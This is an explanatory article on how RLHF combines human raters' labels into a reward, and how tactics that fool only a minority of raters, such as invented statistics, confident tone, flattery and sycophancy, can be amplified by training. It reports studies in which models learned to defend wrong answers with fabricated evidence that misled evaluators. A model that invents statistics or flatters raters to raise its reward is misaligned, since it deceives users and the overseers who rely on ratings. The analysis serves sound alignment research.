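# How averaging human approval rewards AI tactics that fool only some raters

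## How do raters' judgments become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of what it writes. People record their approval or disapproval of the model's responses. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and the developer then trains the language model to write responses with high predicted approval. The method suits qualities that no program can verify, unlike whether code runs, which a test suite can check. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, gives the example of deciding which of two poems about a goldfish is better.

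A rater is anyone whose judgment goes into this training, whether a paid annotator or a user tapping a thumbs-up, and a label is one recorded judgment. Raters disagree, but training needs a single number, so many people's labels must at some point be combined into one score. If a tactic wins over a gullible or careless minority and leaves everyone else indifferent, the score may still rise, depending on how developers collect and combine the labels. When it does rise, training favours the tactic.

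### From a response to a trained model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the version of this process that later pipelines copied, and used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The team then sampled four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts and asked contractors to rank them. Each ranking gave between six pairwise comparisons (for four responses) and 36 (for nine). The team trained the reward model on these comparisons. It was a language model whose last layer they had replaced with one that outputs a single number for each response.

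The final stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all. The language model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Raters therefore influence the finished model only through the scores. Unrestrained, this stage tends to drive a model towards whatever strange text happens to score best, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the notation of Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training maximises

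average predicted reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model),

where the divergence measures how far the probabilities of responses have shifted and τ sets the price of shifting them. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between what the developer really wants (a correct answer, say), what human raters approve of, and what the reward model predicts they will approve of. A response can score well because the reward model mispredicts people's approval, in which case a person who reads the response will usually notice that something is wrong. It can also score well because the reward model accurately predicts the approval of people who are mistaken. An exploit, meaning a feature that raises raters' approval without making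 the response better, works in this second way, so a more accurate reward model does not remove it.

### Scores, thumbs and choices

Raters give three kinds of labels. They may score a single response, as the annotators of Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset did when they graded helpfulness from 1 to 5. They may give a response a thumbs up or thumbs down. Or they may choose between two responses to the same prompt. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on these comparisons in practice and sets scores aside.

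Reducing raters' judgments to choices discards information about how strongly they preferred a response. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic let crowdworkers indicate how strongly they preferred one response. The team discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so among those they kept, a strong preference counted exactly as much as a mild one.

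It also matters who gives the label. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Chatbot users get no instructions and choose when to give feedback. But they know what they meant by their question, whereas a contractor has to guess.

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would attach a heart emoji to a message (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). Users did so for about 0.1% of messages, often to close a conversation warmly. The team combined this prediction with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. But optimizing too hard for hearts also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts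 without helping anyone.

OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that had made the model markedly sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company was diagnosing its own failure without a controlled experiment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

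### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write p for the win rate, the share of raters' choices that favour response A over response B, and r for the score of each response. The model assumes that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

which rearranges to

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If 60% of choices favour A, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the score difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. An even split gives a difference of 0, and a 90% win rate gives about 2.20. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding five points to every score wouldn't change any predicted win rate, as Liu and colleagues point out.

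If a language model exactly maximises the objective above, the 0.41 difference in reward multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A rather than B by e^(0.41/τ). With τ at 0.1, a value picked only for illustration, that factor is about sixty. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it moves the model in the same direction, so a modest preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

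### Where the averaging happens

The formula takes a win rate as its input, but many datasets have only one rater's judgment for most pairs of responses. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had one contractor each, to save money. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), who needed data with several raters per item for *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, found that most comparisons in a well-known dataset of Reddit post summaries had a single labeler. On public voting sites, only the person who typed the prompt votes.

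So where does a figure like 0.6 come from? It comes out of the fitting. For every comparison, training penalises the reward model by −ln of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. Take ten raters who each judge a different pair, and suppose that in every pair one response has some feature, the other lacks it, and the two are otherwise equally good. Six raters pick the response with the feature. If the reward model gives that feature a bonus of d points, and σ(d) stands for the win rate that the formula predicts from d, the total penalty is

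−6 ln σ(d) − 4 ln(1 − σ(d)).

This is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, which means d is about 0.41. The fit has averaged the judgments of ten people who never judged the same item. A real reward model is a large neural network that doesn't store a separate bonus for each feature, but it generalises across prompts in a similar way.

The other kinds of label lead to averages too. Fitting scores by least squares recovers the mean score, and fitting thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels recovers the share that are thumbs-up. In each case the reward model receives the prompt and the response but not the rater's identity. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context and prove that with many alternatives the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a response's average win rate against all the others. The underlying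 assumption, as Halpern and colleagues put it, is that annotators are "interchangeable sensors of a single value system."

Some datasets have several people label each item. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two domain experts judge every pair, and HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators. Only when an item has more than one label can the developer choose a rule for using them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say in *Diverging Preferences* (2024) that majority voting is standard, and they also tried treating each annotator's label as a separate training example. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a third rule, which averages the three labels that agree best and rounds the result.

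### An invented statistic

Raters might compare two answers to a question about whether working from home makes people more productive. The answers are identical except that one adds that 73% of firms in a recent survey reported a gain. No such survey exists. Some raters find the number impressive and prefer that answer. Most do not react to the number. A few look for the survey, fail to find it, and object.

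The statistic is an exploit. The raters it impresses are susceptible raters, and ε is their share of all raters. Neutral raters don't react to it, so if the interface forces them to choose between two otherwise equal answers, they effectively choose at random. Raters who object to the statistic favor the answer without it, and the reward depends heavily on how many of them there are.

Research on citations suggests that these kinds of raters are realistic. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot questions and rated their trust in each answer, which came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more. Participants checked citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%, and merely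 hovering over a link to see its address counted as a check. Checking was associated with lower trust, and answers with random citations that participants had checked were trusted no more than answers without citations. The averages cannot show whether citations raised trust a lot for a few people or slightly for many.

Votes show a similar pattern. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users comparing chatbots that search the web. For a sample of roughly 800 conversations, they tested whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting and irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost equally, with Bradley–Terry coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273. In an otherwise even contest, one extra unit of either on the study's normalised scale corresponds to a win rate of about 57%. These are correlations, and answers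 with many citations may be better in ways the analysis missed. Still, Bai and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2022. Their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, despite instructions to reward only honest answers.

Some specialists vote against extra or mismatched citations. Researchers voting in Zhao and colleagues' *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, favoured relevant, correctly attributed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed those votes and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered a response's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, other things equal. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, annotators with PhD-level training were less likely to favour responses whose in-text citations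 did not match the reference list. Both the questions and the raters differed from those in Search Arena, so expertise may not fully explain the results.

### Four kinds of poor rater

Raters can disagree without any of them being poor raters. Someone who votes for short answers because they like them is expressing a taste. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to differences of that sort or to ambiguous prompts. Poor raters give labels that don't track quality, and they go wrong in different ways.

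A random clicker chooses without reading, perhaps to get through a paid batch. A rater who takes shortcuts favors an answer for a surface feature, such as being longer or sounding more confident. A persuaded rater reads carefully but comes to believe something false. A saboteur votes against their honest judgment to steer the model.

Raters take shortcuts often enough that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Sincere persuasion is more troubling, because trying harder does not prevent it. For a question-answering task, Wen and colleagues gave evaluators the source passage and three minutes, and paid them twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. After RLHF, the model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or fabricated evidence, and the evaluators approved of its answers more often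 although its accuracy had barely changed. Raters may also mislead on purpose. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that they can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, since doing so can move the learned reward towards what they want.

Raters who click at random only add noise. If they make up a share q of raters, a true win rate p becomes (1 − q)p + q/2. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.2, the win rate falls to 0.58 and the score difference shrinks from 0.41 to 0.32. However many of these raters there are, they cannot on average turn a winning response into a losing one. Their clicks can favor one response by chance in a small dataset, but this error shrinks as the dataset grows. The typical error in a win rate is five percentage points with 100 random clicks and half a point with 10,000.

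The errors of shortcut users, persuaded raters and saboteurs depend on what the response contains, so they can skew the average in the same direction. If a fifth of raters always choose the more confident answer, that answer gets an unearned bonus whenever the answers differ in confidence, and collecting ten times as many labels only measures the bonus more precisely. If some raters overrate long responses and others overrate short ones, their errors can cancel and leave the average about right. But training favours whatever still scores well after averaging, so it amplifies the features on which the errors did not cancel.

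## Why does fooling one rater in ten raise the reward?

Suppose one rater in ten falls for the invented statistic and the other nine don't react to it. The nine rate the response as they would have without it, so the tenth rater's approval raises the average. How much the average changes depends on whether raters score responses or choose between them, and on whether the other nine really are indifferent.

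### Scores

If a share ε of raters give an answer δ extra points because of the statistic, and nobody else changes their score, the mean score rises by

εδ.

If 10% of raters give an answer 3 extra points on a 7-point scale, its mean score rises by 0.3, and a reward model fitted to the scores predicts 0.3 more for answers containing such a statistic. The model would learn the same bonus for a real improvement that earned one extra point from 30% of raters. A reward based on a low quantile of the scores would respond differently.

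The scale limits δ, so a rater who would have given the plain answer a 5 can add only 2 points. One rater in ten can add at most 0.6 to the mean, by going from a 1 to a 7. Raters who dislike the statistic lower the mean in the same way. If a share ω of raters take off d points each, the mean changes by εδ − ωd, so 5% of raters taking off 6 points each would cancel the 0.3 gain.

### Choices between two answers

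Now let raters compare two answers that are identical apart from the statistic. Susceptible raters always pick the answer with the statistic, and the others pick it with probability q. The win rate is then

p = ε + (1 − ε)q.

Neutral raters flip a coin, so q is 1/2. With ε at 0.1, the win rate is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns that into a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. For any ε, as long as everyone else is neutral,

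gain = ln((1 + ε) / (1 − ε)),

which is close to 2ε when ε is small. One susceptible rater in a hundred gives a gain of 0.02, and one in five gives 0.41. This assumes that every label counts separately, since taking a panel's majority label first would change the arithmetic.

With unlimited data, fooling even a tiny share of raters would raise the reward, but a real dataset can be too small to show the effect. Suppose an answer with an invented statistic wins 55% of comparisons against answers without one, a 5-point edge over an even split. A reward model can learn that edge fairly reliably from about 400 such comparisons, because the typical error is then 2.5 points. If only 1% of raters are susceptible, the edge is half a point, and learning it as reliably takes 40,000 comparisons.

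An exploit can raise the reward even if susceptible raters fall for it only some of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through the same steps for raters whose judgment shifts because the work distresses them. If a share f of the labels come from such raters, and their chance of picking a given kind of response rises by s, its win rate rises by f × s. If a fifth of the labels came from these raters and their chance rose by 15 percentage points, the win rate in an even contest would rise from 0.50 to 0.53, and the reward would rise by about 0.12. These numbers are illustrative, and the size of any such effect in real preference data is still unknown.

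Collecting more labels does not remove such a shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that correlation among raters' judgments does not change the shift's average size either, but it makes every estimate noisier. In one example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Those raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones.

In all these formulas, ε is a share of labels, not people. If a twentieth of raters are careless and work twice as fast as the careful ones, they supply almost a tenth of the labels.

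### When the other raters object

The gain of 0.20 depended on the other nine raters flipping coins. If they lean against the statistic, q falls below one half. Requiring p to exceed 1/2 and rearranging gives the condition under which the exploit still wins:

ε > (1/2 − q) / (1 − q).

For the invented statistic to win more than half of comparisons, more than 17% of raters must be susceptible at q = 0.4, 29% at q = 0.3, and 50% if all the others object every time. When one rater in ten is susceptible, the other nine must choose the statistic more than 44% of the time, so a fairly mild dislike among them is enough to make the exploit lose. At q = 0.3, for example, the win rate is only 0.37. The score difference is then −0.53, and training pushes the model away from inventing statistics.

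The value of q is an average, and it may combine many indifferent raters with a few hostile ones. Suppose that a share ω of all raters are firm objectors who never choose the statistic, and that everyone who is neither susceptible nor an objector is neutral. The win rate becomes

p = 1/2 + (ε − ω)/2.

Neutral raters don't affect whether the exploit raises the reward. It does so whenever it fools more people than it annoys, so fooling one rater in ten is enough if fewer than one in ten object. The claim that fooling a small minority raises the reward therefore depends on nearly everyone else being neutral, and whether they are is an empirical question.

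q can fall even if careful raters don't notice that the statistic is invented. For example, the statistic might replace a useful example that those raters wanted. When a tenth of raters are susceptible, the exploit can make up for any flaw that lowers the answer's score among the rest by less than about 0.22. So training can reward a response that nine out of ten raters consider slightly worse.

Neutral raters reduce the gain because their random choices pull the win rate towards one half. Filtering out those choices to remove noise can therefore make a small minority's mistake look like a strong consensus. Suppose 10% of raters are susceptible, 2% are objectors and 88% are neutral. The win rate is 54%, for a gain of 0.16. If the developer discards the comparisons with the weakest preferences, as Bai and colleagues did at Anthropic, and this removes all the neutral raters' choices, ten of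 every twelve remaining choices favour the statistic and the gain rises to 1.61.

Voluntary feedback may have a similar effect, since people with no opinion seldom vote. Suppose a thousand users see an ordinary answer, and ten give it a thumbs up and ten a thumbs down. If an exploit persuades ten more users to press thumbs up, approval among voters rises from 50% to 67%, even though the exploit swayed only 1% of users.

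### What happens to strong feelings

In a real dataset, a response is compared with many different responses, not only with an otherwise identical one that lacks the statistic. The reward model must find one score per response that best fits all the results. By the Borda theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues, these scores rank responses by their average win rates. The theorem has become a common way to think about RLHF. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of machine learning systems that combine many people's preferences, An and Du (2026) treat preference training as a voting rule that developers often adopt unintentionally.

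The reasoning behind the theorem is short. At the best fit, moving any one score slightly up or down cannot reduce the penalty for wrong predictions. For a response a, that condition works out to

sum over all c of σ(r_a − r_c) = sum over all c of p(a, c),

where c runs through all the responses, p(a, c) is the share of raters who choose a over c, and σ, as before, turns a score difference into a win rate. The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for a, and the right side is the number it actually achieved. The left side grows as r_a grows, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score at all.

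A second result shows how much any one rater can contribute. Siththaranjan and colleagues write the Borda count of a response a as

BC(a) = E[F(u(a, z))].

z stands for a rater, and u(a, z) is how much that rater values the response a. F converts this value into a rank, the fraction of all responses that the rater values less, with ties counting as half. E is the average over raters. A neutral rater, who sees no difference between the responses, contributes 0.5 to each response's average, while a susceptible rater, who puts the answer with the statistic above all the others, contributes 1 to that answer's average. With one susceptible rater in ten, the average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, the same as before.

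In a comparison, a rater who finds the statistic slightly better than the alternatives contributes 1, the same as a rater who thinks it is the best thing they have ever read. Comparisons therefore limit how much one enthusiastic rater can add. With scores, the only limit is the end of the scale, because Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a least-squares fit recovers the average, E[u(a, z)], without converting the scores to ranks.

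The two kinds of label can therefore favour different exploits. For example, one tactic might thrill 10% of raters, who each add 6 points, while another mildly pleases a different 15%, who each add 1 point.

| Tactic | Gain in mean score | Win rate against a plain answer | Bradley–Terry gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrills 10% of raters | 0.60 | 55% | 0.20 |
| Mildly pleases 15% of raters | 0.15 | 57.5% | 0.30 |

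A model trained on scores would learn a tactic that a few people adore more readily than one with slightly broader but much weaker appeal. A model trained on comparisons would do the reverse, so collecting comparisons protects against the first tactic but helps the second.

The cap also applies to objections. Suppose an exploit gains 1 point from 10% of raters and loses 6 points from another 5%. The mean score falls by 0.2. In comparisons, each objector has only one vote, so the exploit wins 52.5% of the time and its reward rises by 0.10. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a harmful case like this, in which an imaginary chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. A few users badly need those grants, but a chatbot trained on comparisons learns not to mention them.

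They also ran a small simulation in which half the raters greatly valued the top fifth of the alternatives and the other half saw no value in them, so those alternatives had the highest average value. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average value, as the theorem predicts.

Roughly speaking, the two methods agree on the ranking whenever raters differ from the average in the same random way for every response. An exploit breaks this condition because it changes some raters' opinions only of the responses that contain it.

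Real raters are less consistent than the identity assumes. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) model each person as choosing with some randomness, but more reliably the more they care. Strength of preference then affects the win rate. Someone who mildly prefers the statistic might choose it 55% of the time and someone who strongly prefers it 99%, but no preference can push that rate above 100%. They prove that when each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee finding the response that people value most on average, however many people take part.

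Gölz and colleagues also show that a tiny minority can decide a ranking against the wishes of nearly everyone else, depending on which responses developers choose to compare. In a hypothetical example that follows their construction, almost every comparison involves a third, much better answer. 95% of raters choose the plain answer over it only 2% of the time, and the answer with the invented statistic over it only 1% of the time. The other 5% always choose the answer with the statistic and pick at random between the other two.

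The plain answer beats the strong answer 4.4% of the time, and the answer with the statistic beats it 6.0% of the time. The fit therefore scores the answer with the statistic about 0.32 higher than the plain one. Yet if raters compared these two directly, the plain answer would win about 64% of the time. Most raters do object to the statistic, but their objection barely lowers its win rate against the strong answer, since both answers almost always lose that comparison anyway.

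So the opposition threshold holds when answers compete with each other directly, but an exploit can get past it when they don't. The construction requires the model in training to write a mix of responses very different from the mix that raters compared. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the problem can get when the two mixes match.

### How training enlarges the gain

A gain of 0.20 is modest, but training does not pass it on in proportion. A model that exactly maximised the training objective, with its price τ on drifting from the starting model, would give each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/τ), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. If answers with the statistic score g higher than otherwise equal answers, training multiplies the odds of including it by

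e^(g/τ).

Suppose the starting model invents a statistic in 1% of its answers and τ is 0.05. Then g/τ is about 4, and the odds grow about 55-fold, from 1:99 to 55:99. The trained model invents a statistic in 36% of its answers, even though nine raters in ten were indifferent to it. The next table shows other cases, all starting from 1%.

| Susceptible raters (the rest neutral) | Gain | Share of answers after training, τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.03 |
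|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 2.7% | 7.0% | 22% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 7.0% | 36% | 89% |
| 20% | 0.41 | 37% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Small changes in either quantity have large effects. At the middle setting, increasing the proportion of susceptible raters from 5% to 10% raises the exploit's final share from 7% to 36%. When 2% of raters are susceptible, the exploit remains uncommon even with the weakest penalty in the table.

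Developers use penalties of this size. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports experiments at 0.05 with two small models and at 0.1 with another, and in one test 0.03 gave better results than 0.05. Thinking Machines calls 0.05 a moderate value and a good starting point in the documentation for its model-training service, though its default is no penalty. But τ means little without the scale of the reward, because only the ratio g/τ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. Training algorithms also apply the penalty in different ways, so the table shows how sensitive the outcome is but does not predict what a particular model will do.

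*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) traces the familiar loss of variety during training to the same exponential. With τ as low as 0.001, the ideal model effectively settles on a single solution. The paper also points out that if two responses earn equal rewards, training leaves their relative odds unchanged at any value of τ. A rare tactic therefore stays rare relative to more common responses that earn the same reward.

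In practice, some answers with an invented statistic are more convincing than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a trait then becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(reward/τ) is higher among answers with the trait than among answers without it. When τ is small, the highest rewards dominate that average, so clumsy versions of an exploit do little to stop it from spreading.

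For example, the starting model might word its statistic in ten equally common ways. Nine are plausible and win 60% of choices against the plain answer. The tenth is absurd and loses 99% of the time, which gives it a score of about −4.6 relative to the plain answer and lowers the average score of the ten below the plain answer's. At any τ below about 10, including every value in the table, the model still learns to drop the absurd version and write the other nine more often. It would learn to invent fewer statistics only under an extremely strong penalty.

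Shapira and colleagues tested this step on publicly available reward models, using sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's false belief. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

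They then sampled several responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. It's unclear from the experiment whether a small minority of raters or most of them caused the difference in reward, because a reward model stores only the combined result.

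When the best of several samples is selected, a small gain in reward can have the same effect as a large one, because only the ranking matters. If a tactic appeared in 1% of samples and the answers were otherwise exactly equal, any positive bonus would raise its share of selected answers to 47% with 64 samples. Ordinary differences in quality weaken this effect, since a small bonus then seldom changes which answer ranks first.

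### What holds an exploit back

Training can reinforce only what the model already tries. One pass through 31,000 prompts, the number Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, would produce about 310 examples of a tactic that appears in 1% of answers. A tactic that appears once in a million answers would most likely not come up, and even the ideal formula would raise its frequency only to about one answer in 18,000. Shapira and colleagues note that the shift is also negligible when the starting model is nearly certain to behave one way.

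Exploits compete with real improvements, which usually please far more people. Suppose that 1% of the starting model's answers contain the invented statistic, and another 1% contain a helpful example that wins 60% of choices against a plain answer. At τ = 0.05, the helpful example ends up in about 96% of answers, which limits the statistic's rise to 1.6%.

This protection works only if the two features cannot appear together, but a model can give a helpful example and invent a statistic in the same answer. If the starting model includes each one independently, and their gains in reward add together, training multiplies the odds of the statistic by 55 whether or not the answer has the example. The invented statistic then appears in 36% of answers, as before, even though the model also gives more helpful examples. Real improvements therefore offer the best protection when space is short or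 when an honest answer contradicts the exploit, for example by saying that no good survey exists.

A developer who knows about the exploit can also cancel its bonus directly. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction to the reward that stops training from making a trait more common. When the exploit adds the same bonus to every answer, the correction is to subtract that bonus, here 0.20, wherever the exploit appears. Detecting the exploit is hard, because flagging every statistic would also penalize real ones, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to invent statistics that the detector misses.

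### Several tactics in one answer

Different people fall for different things. One rater may like an invented statistic, another a confident tone, and a third a compliment on the question. A single answer can contain all three. If each tactic wins over a different 10% of raters and the remaining 70% are neutral, the answer wins 65% of choices against a plain one. This raises the reward by 0.62, slightly more than three gains of 0.20. If raters give scores instead of choosing between answers, three tactics that each add 0.3 to the mean add exactly 0.9 together.

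The effect on the trained model is even larger. Suppose each tactic appears independently in 1% of the starting model's answers, so about 3% contain at least one. With τ at 0.05, the ideal trained model uses at least one tactic in 75% of its answers and two or more in 32%, even though no tactic fools more than a tenth of the raters.

The gain from combining three tactics depends heavily on how much the groups they fool overlap. When raters compare answers, the second and third tactics add nothing if the same 10% of raters fall for all three, because those raters already choose the answer every time. If susceptibility to each tactic is independent, about 27% of raters fall for at least one, and the combined gain is 0.56. When raters give scores instead, tactics that fool the same people can keep adding points until those people give the top score.

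But a reward model may not learn about the overlap. If most of its training data shows each tactic on its own, it may learn a separate bonus of 0.20 for each and predict a total of 0.60 for an answer with all three. That prediction would be about right if each tactic fooled a different minority of raters, and three times too high if all three fooled the same one. It would also be wrong if raters who overlook a single compliment were irritated by an answer full of flattery, confident claims and suspicious percentages. The reward model could learn to score such answers lower only after raters had judged some of them.

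Adding tactics can also annoy more raters. If each tactic fools 10% of raters and annoys a separate 5%, three tactics win over a net 15% of raters, which gives a win rate of 57.5% and a reward gain of 0.30. If each tactic annoys as many raters as it fools, adding more tactics doesn't raise the reward.

### Evidence that small shares matter

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) found that one ordinary user's votes can change a model's behaviour for everyone who uses it. In the main test, a tenth of the 2,000 training examples were manipulated, a far larger share than one person would contribute to a popular chatbot's feedback. But ε depends on the labels that bear on the same feature, and those may be few. On an obscure subject, one determined person could supply nearly all of them, leaving few neutral or opposing raters to lower the win rate.

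## How uneven is the quality of preference labels?

The calculations so far assumed that each rater always falls for the invented statistic, always objects to it, or chooses at random. The data suggest that ordinary raters are erratic some of the time, more on some subjects than on others, and that even experts often disagree. A developer therefore probably couldn't remove most of the bad labels by finding and dropping a few careless raters.

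### The same rater, asked twice

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for cases in which one person had scored nearly the same thing twice. For PRISM, about 1,500 people around the world talked to chatbots and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. For PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various requests. The team found similar pairs using software that measures how close two prompts are in meaning, and counted a rater as inconsistent on a pair if the two scores differed by 15 points or more.

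| Dataset | Similar pairs scored by the same rater | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine among typical raters. That may well be right, but these counts overstate it.

The two PRISM rates look incompatible, probably because they come from different sets of pairs. Elsewhere in the paper, the team counts 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, 55% of them inconsistent, which is close to the median rater's 56.4%. But the software matched prompts, and two replies to the same prompt can differ in quality. A rater who gives one reply 80 and another 40 may have preferred the first. Even in the table, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same reply.

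PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of the seven, the researchers judged one prompt worse than the other. For example, one prompt asked how a named school records its pupils' grades, and the other asked what personal details the school keeps. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought a sensible person should.

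The other three PluriHarms pairs are a cleaner test, because each pair is one request worded two ways. A rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

In PRISM, some raters also scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average gap of 35. One person gave a chatbot's ordinary answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The team examined only the inconsistent repeats, so these cases show how much a rater's scores can vary but not how often this happens.

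### Unsteady raters lean one way

Dropping inconsistent raters from PluriHarms noticeably changed the average, so they were not just adding noise. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means that the rater scores a theme consistently, and a ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to the scores.

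Raters with above-median ratios scored harm 13.2 points lower on average than the others. Across all raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. An average that weights all raters equally is therefore more permissive than an average of the steadier raters alone.

A rater who separates mild requests from serious ones within a theme also gets a higher ratio, and gives lower scores on average than a rater who marks the whole theme as dangerous. Part of the 13-point gap may therefore reflect discernment or a lenient standard rather than unsteadiness.

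Ghafouri and colleagues tested how the choice of raters changes the majority harm verdict on the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the score passed 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts (about 11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the other half. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but that figure seems to add the two counts. Even 11% is a lot for a choice that developers seldom report, though the team leaves open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

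### No separate group of bad raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' consistency formed a single continuous spread, with most raters more consistent than chance by varying amounts. They did not find the separate steady and erratic clusters that a developer hoping to remove a few bad raters would like to see.

The team also could not predict which raters would be erratic. Among 97 of the PluriHarms raters, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological measures each had at most a small effect. In the team's statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variation in the ratio, and differences between raters for about 11%. The same person can be steady about one subject and erratic about another, so screening people by background would achieve little. Screening them by their behaviour might still help, but there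 would be no obvious cutoff between good and bad raters.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistencies aren't simply due to raters not paying attention. Someone who drags a slider without reading could give a greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100, but the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently. The paper adds that they depend on wording and subject, which random clicking would not explain.

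The first reply is hard to assess because no figures are given for that group. The second has better support. Only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart to a harmless pair of questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% for the reactor pair. Someone who picked every score at random would have a gap that large about half the time, so the 5% figure implies that such people make up at most about a tenth of the PluriHarms raters.

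But a rater may read an easy question properly and skim a technical one, which would produce the same pattern. The data do not distinguish skimming from real uncertainty about how dangerous the reactor request was.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to sort the 44 exact repeats by cause. They judged that in 25 the rater had no real opinion, and that in 14 the rater had formed one on the spot from whatever stood out. Another four looked like misunderstandings or unread replies. In one of those, the chatbot had merely repeated the user's message, and the rater scored it 47 one time and 1 another. The last case seemed to be a real but unsettled view. The researchers could not observe what the raters were thinking and used the type of content as one clue, so the proportions are only suggestive.

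The distinction still matters for exploits because a rater who builds a judgment from whatever stands out may be easier to sway with a striking number than a rater with no opinion, who adds noise.

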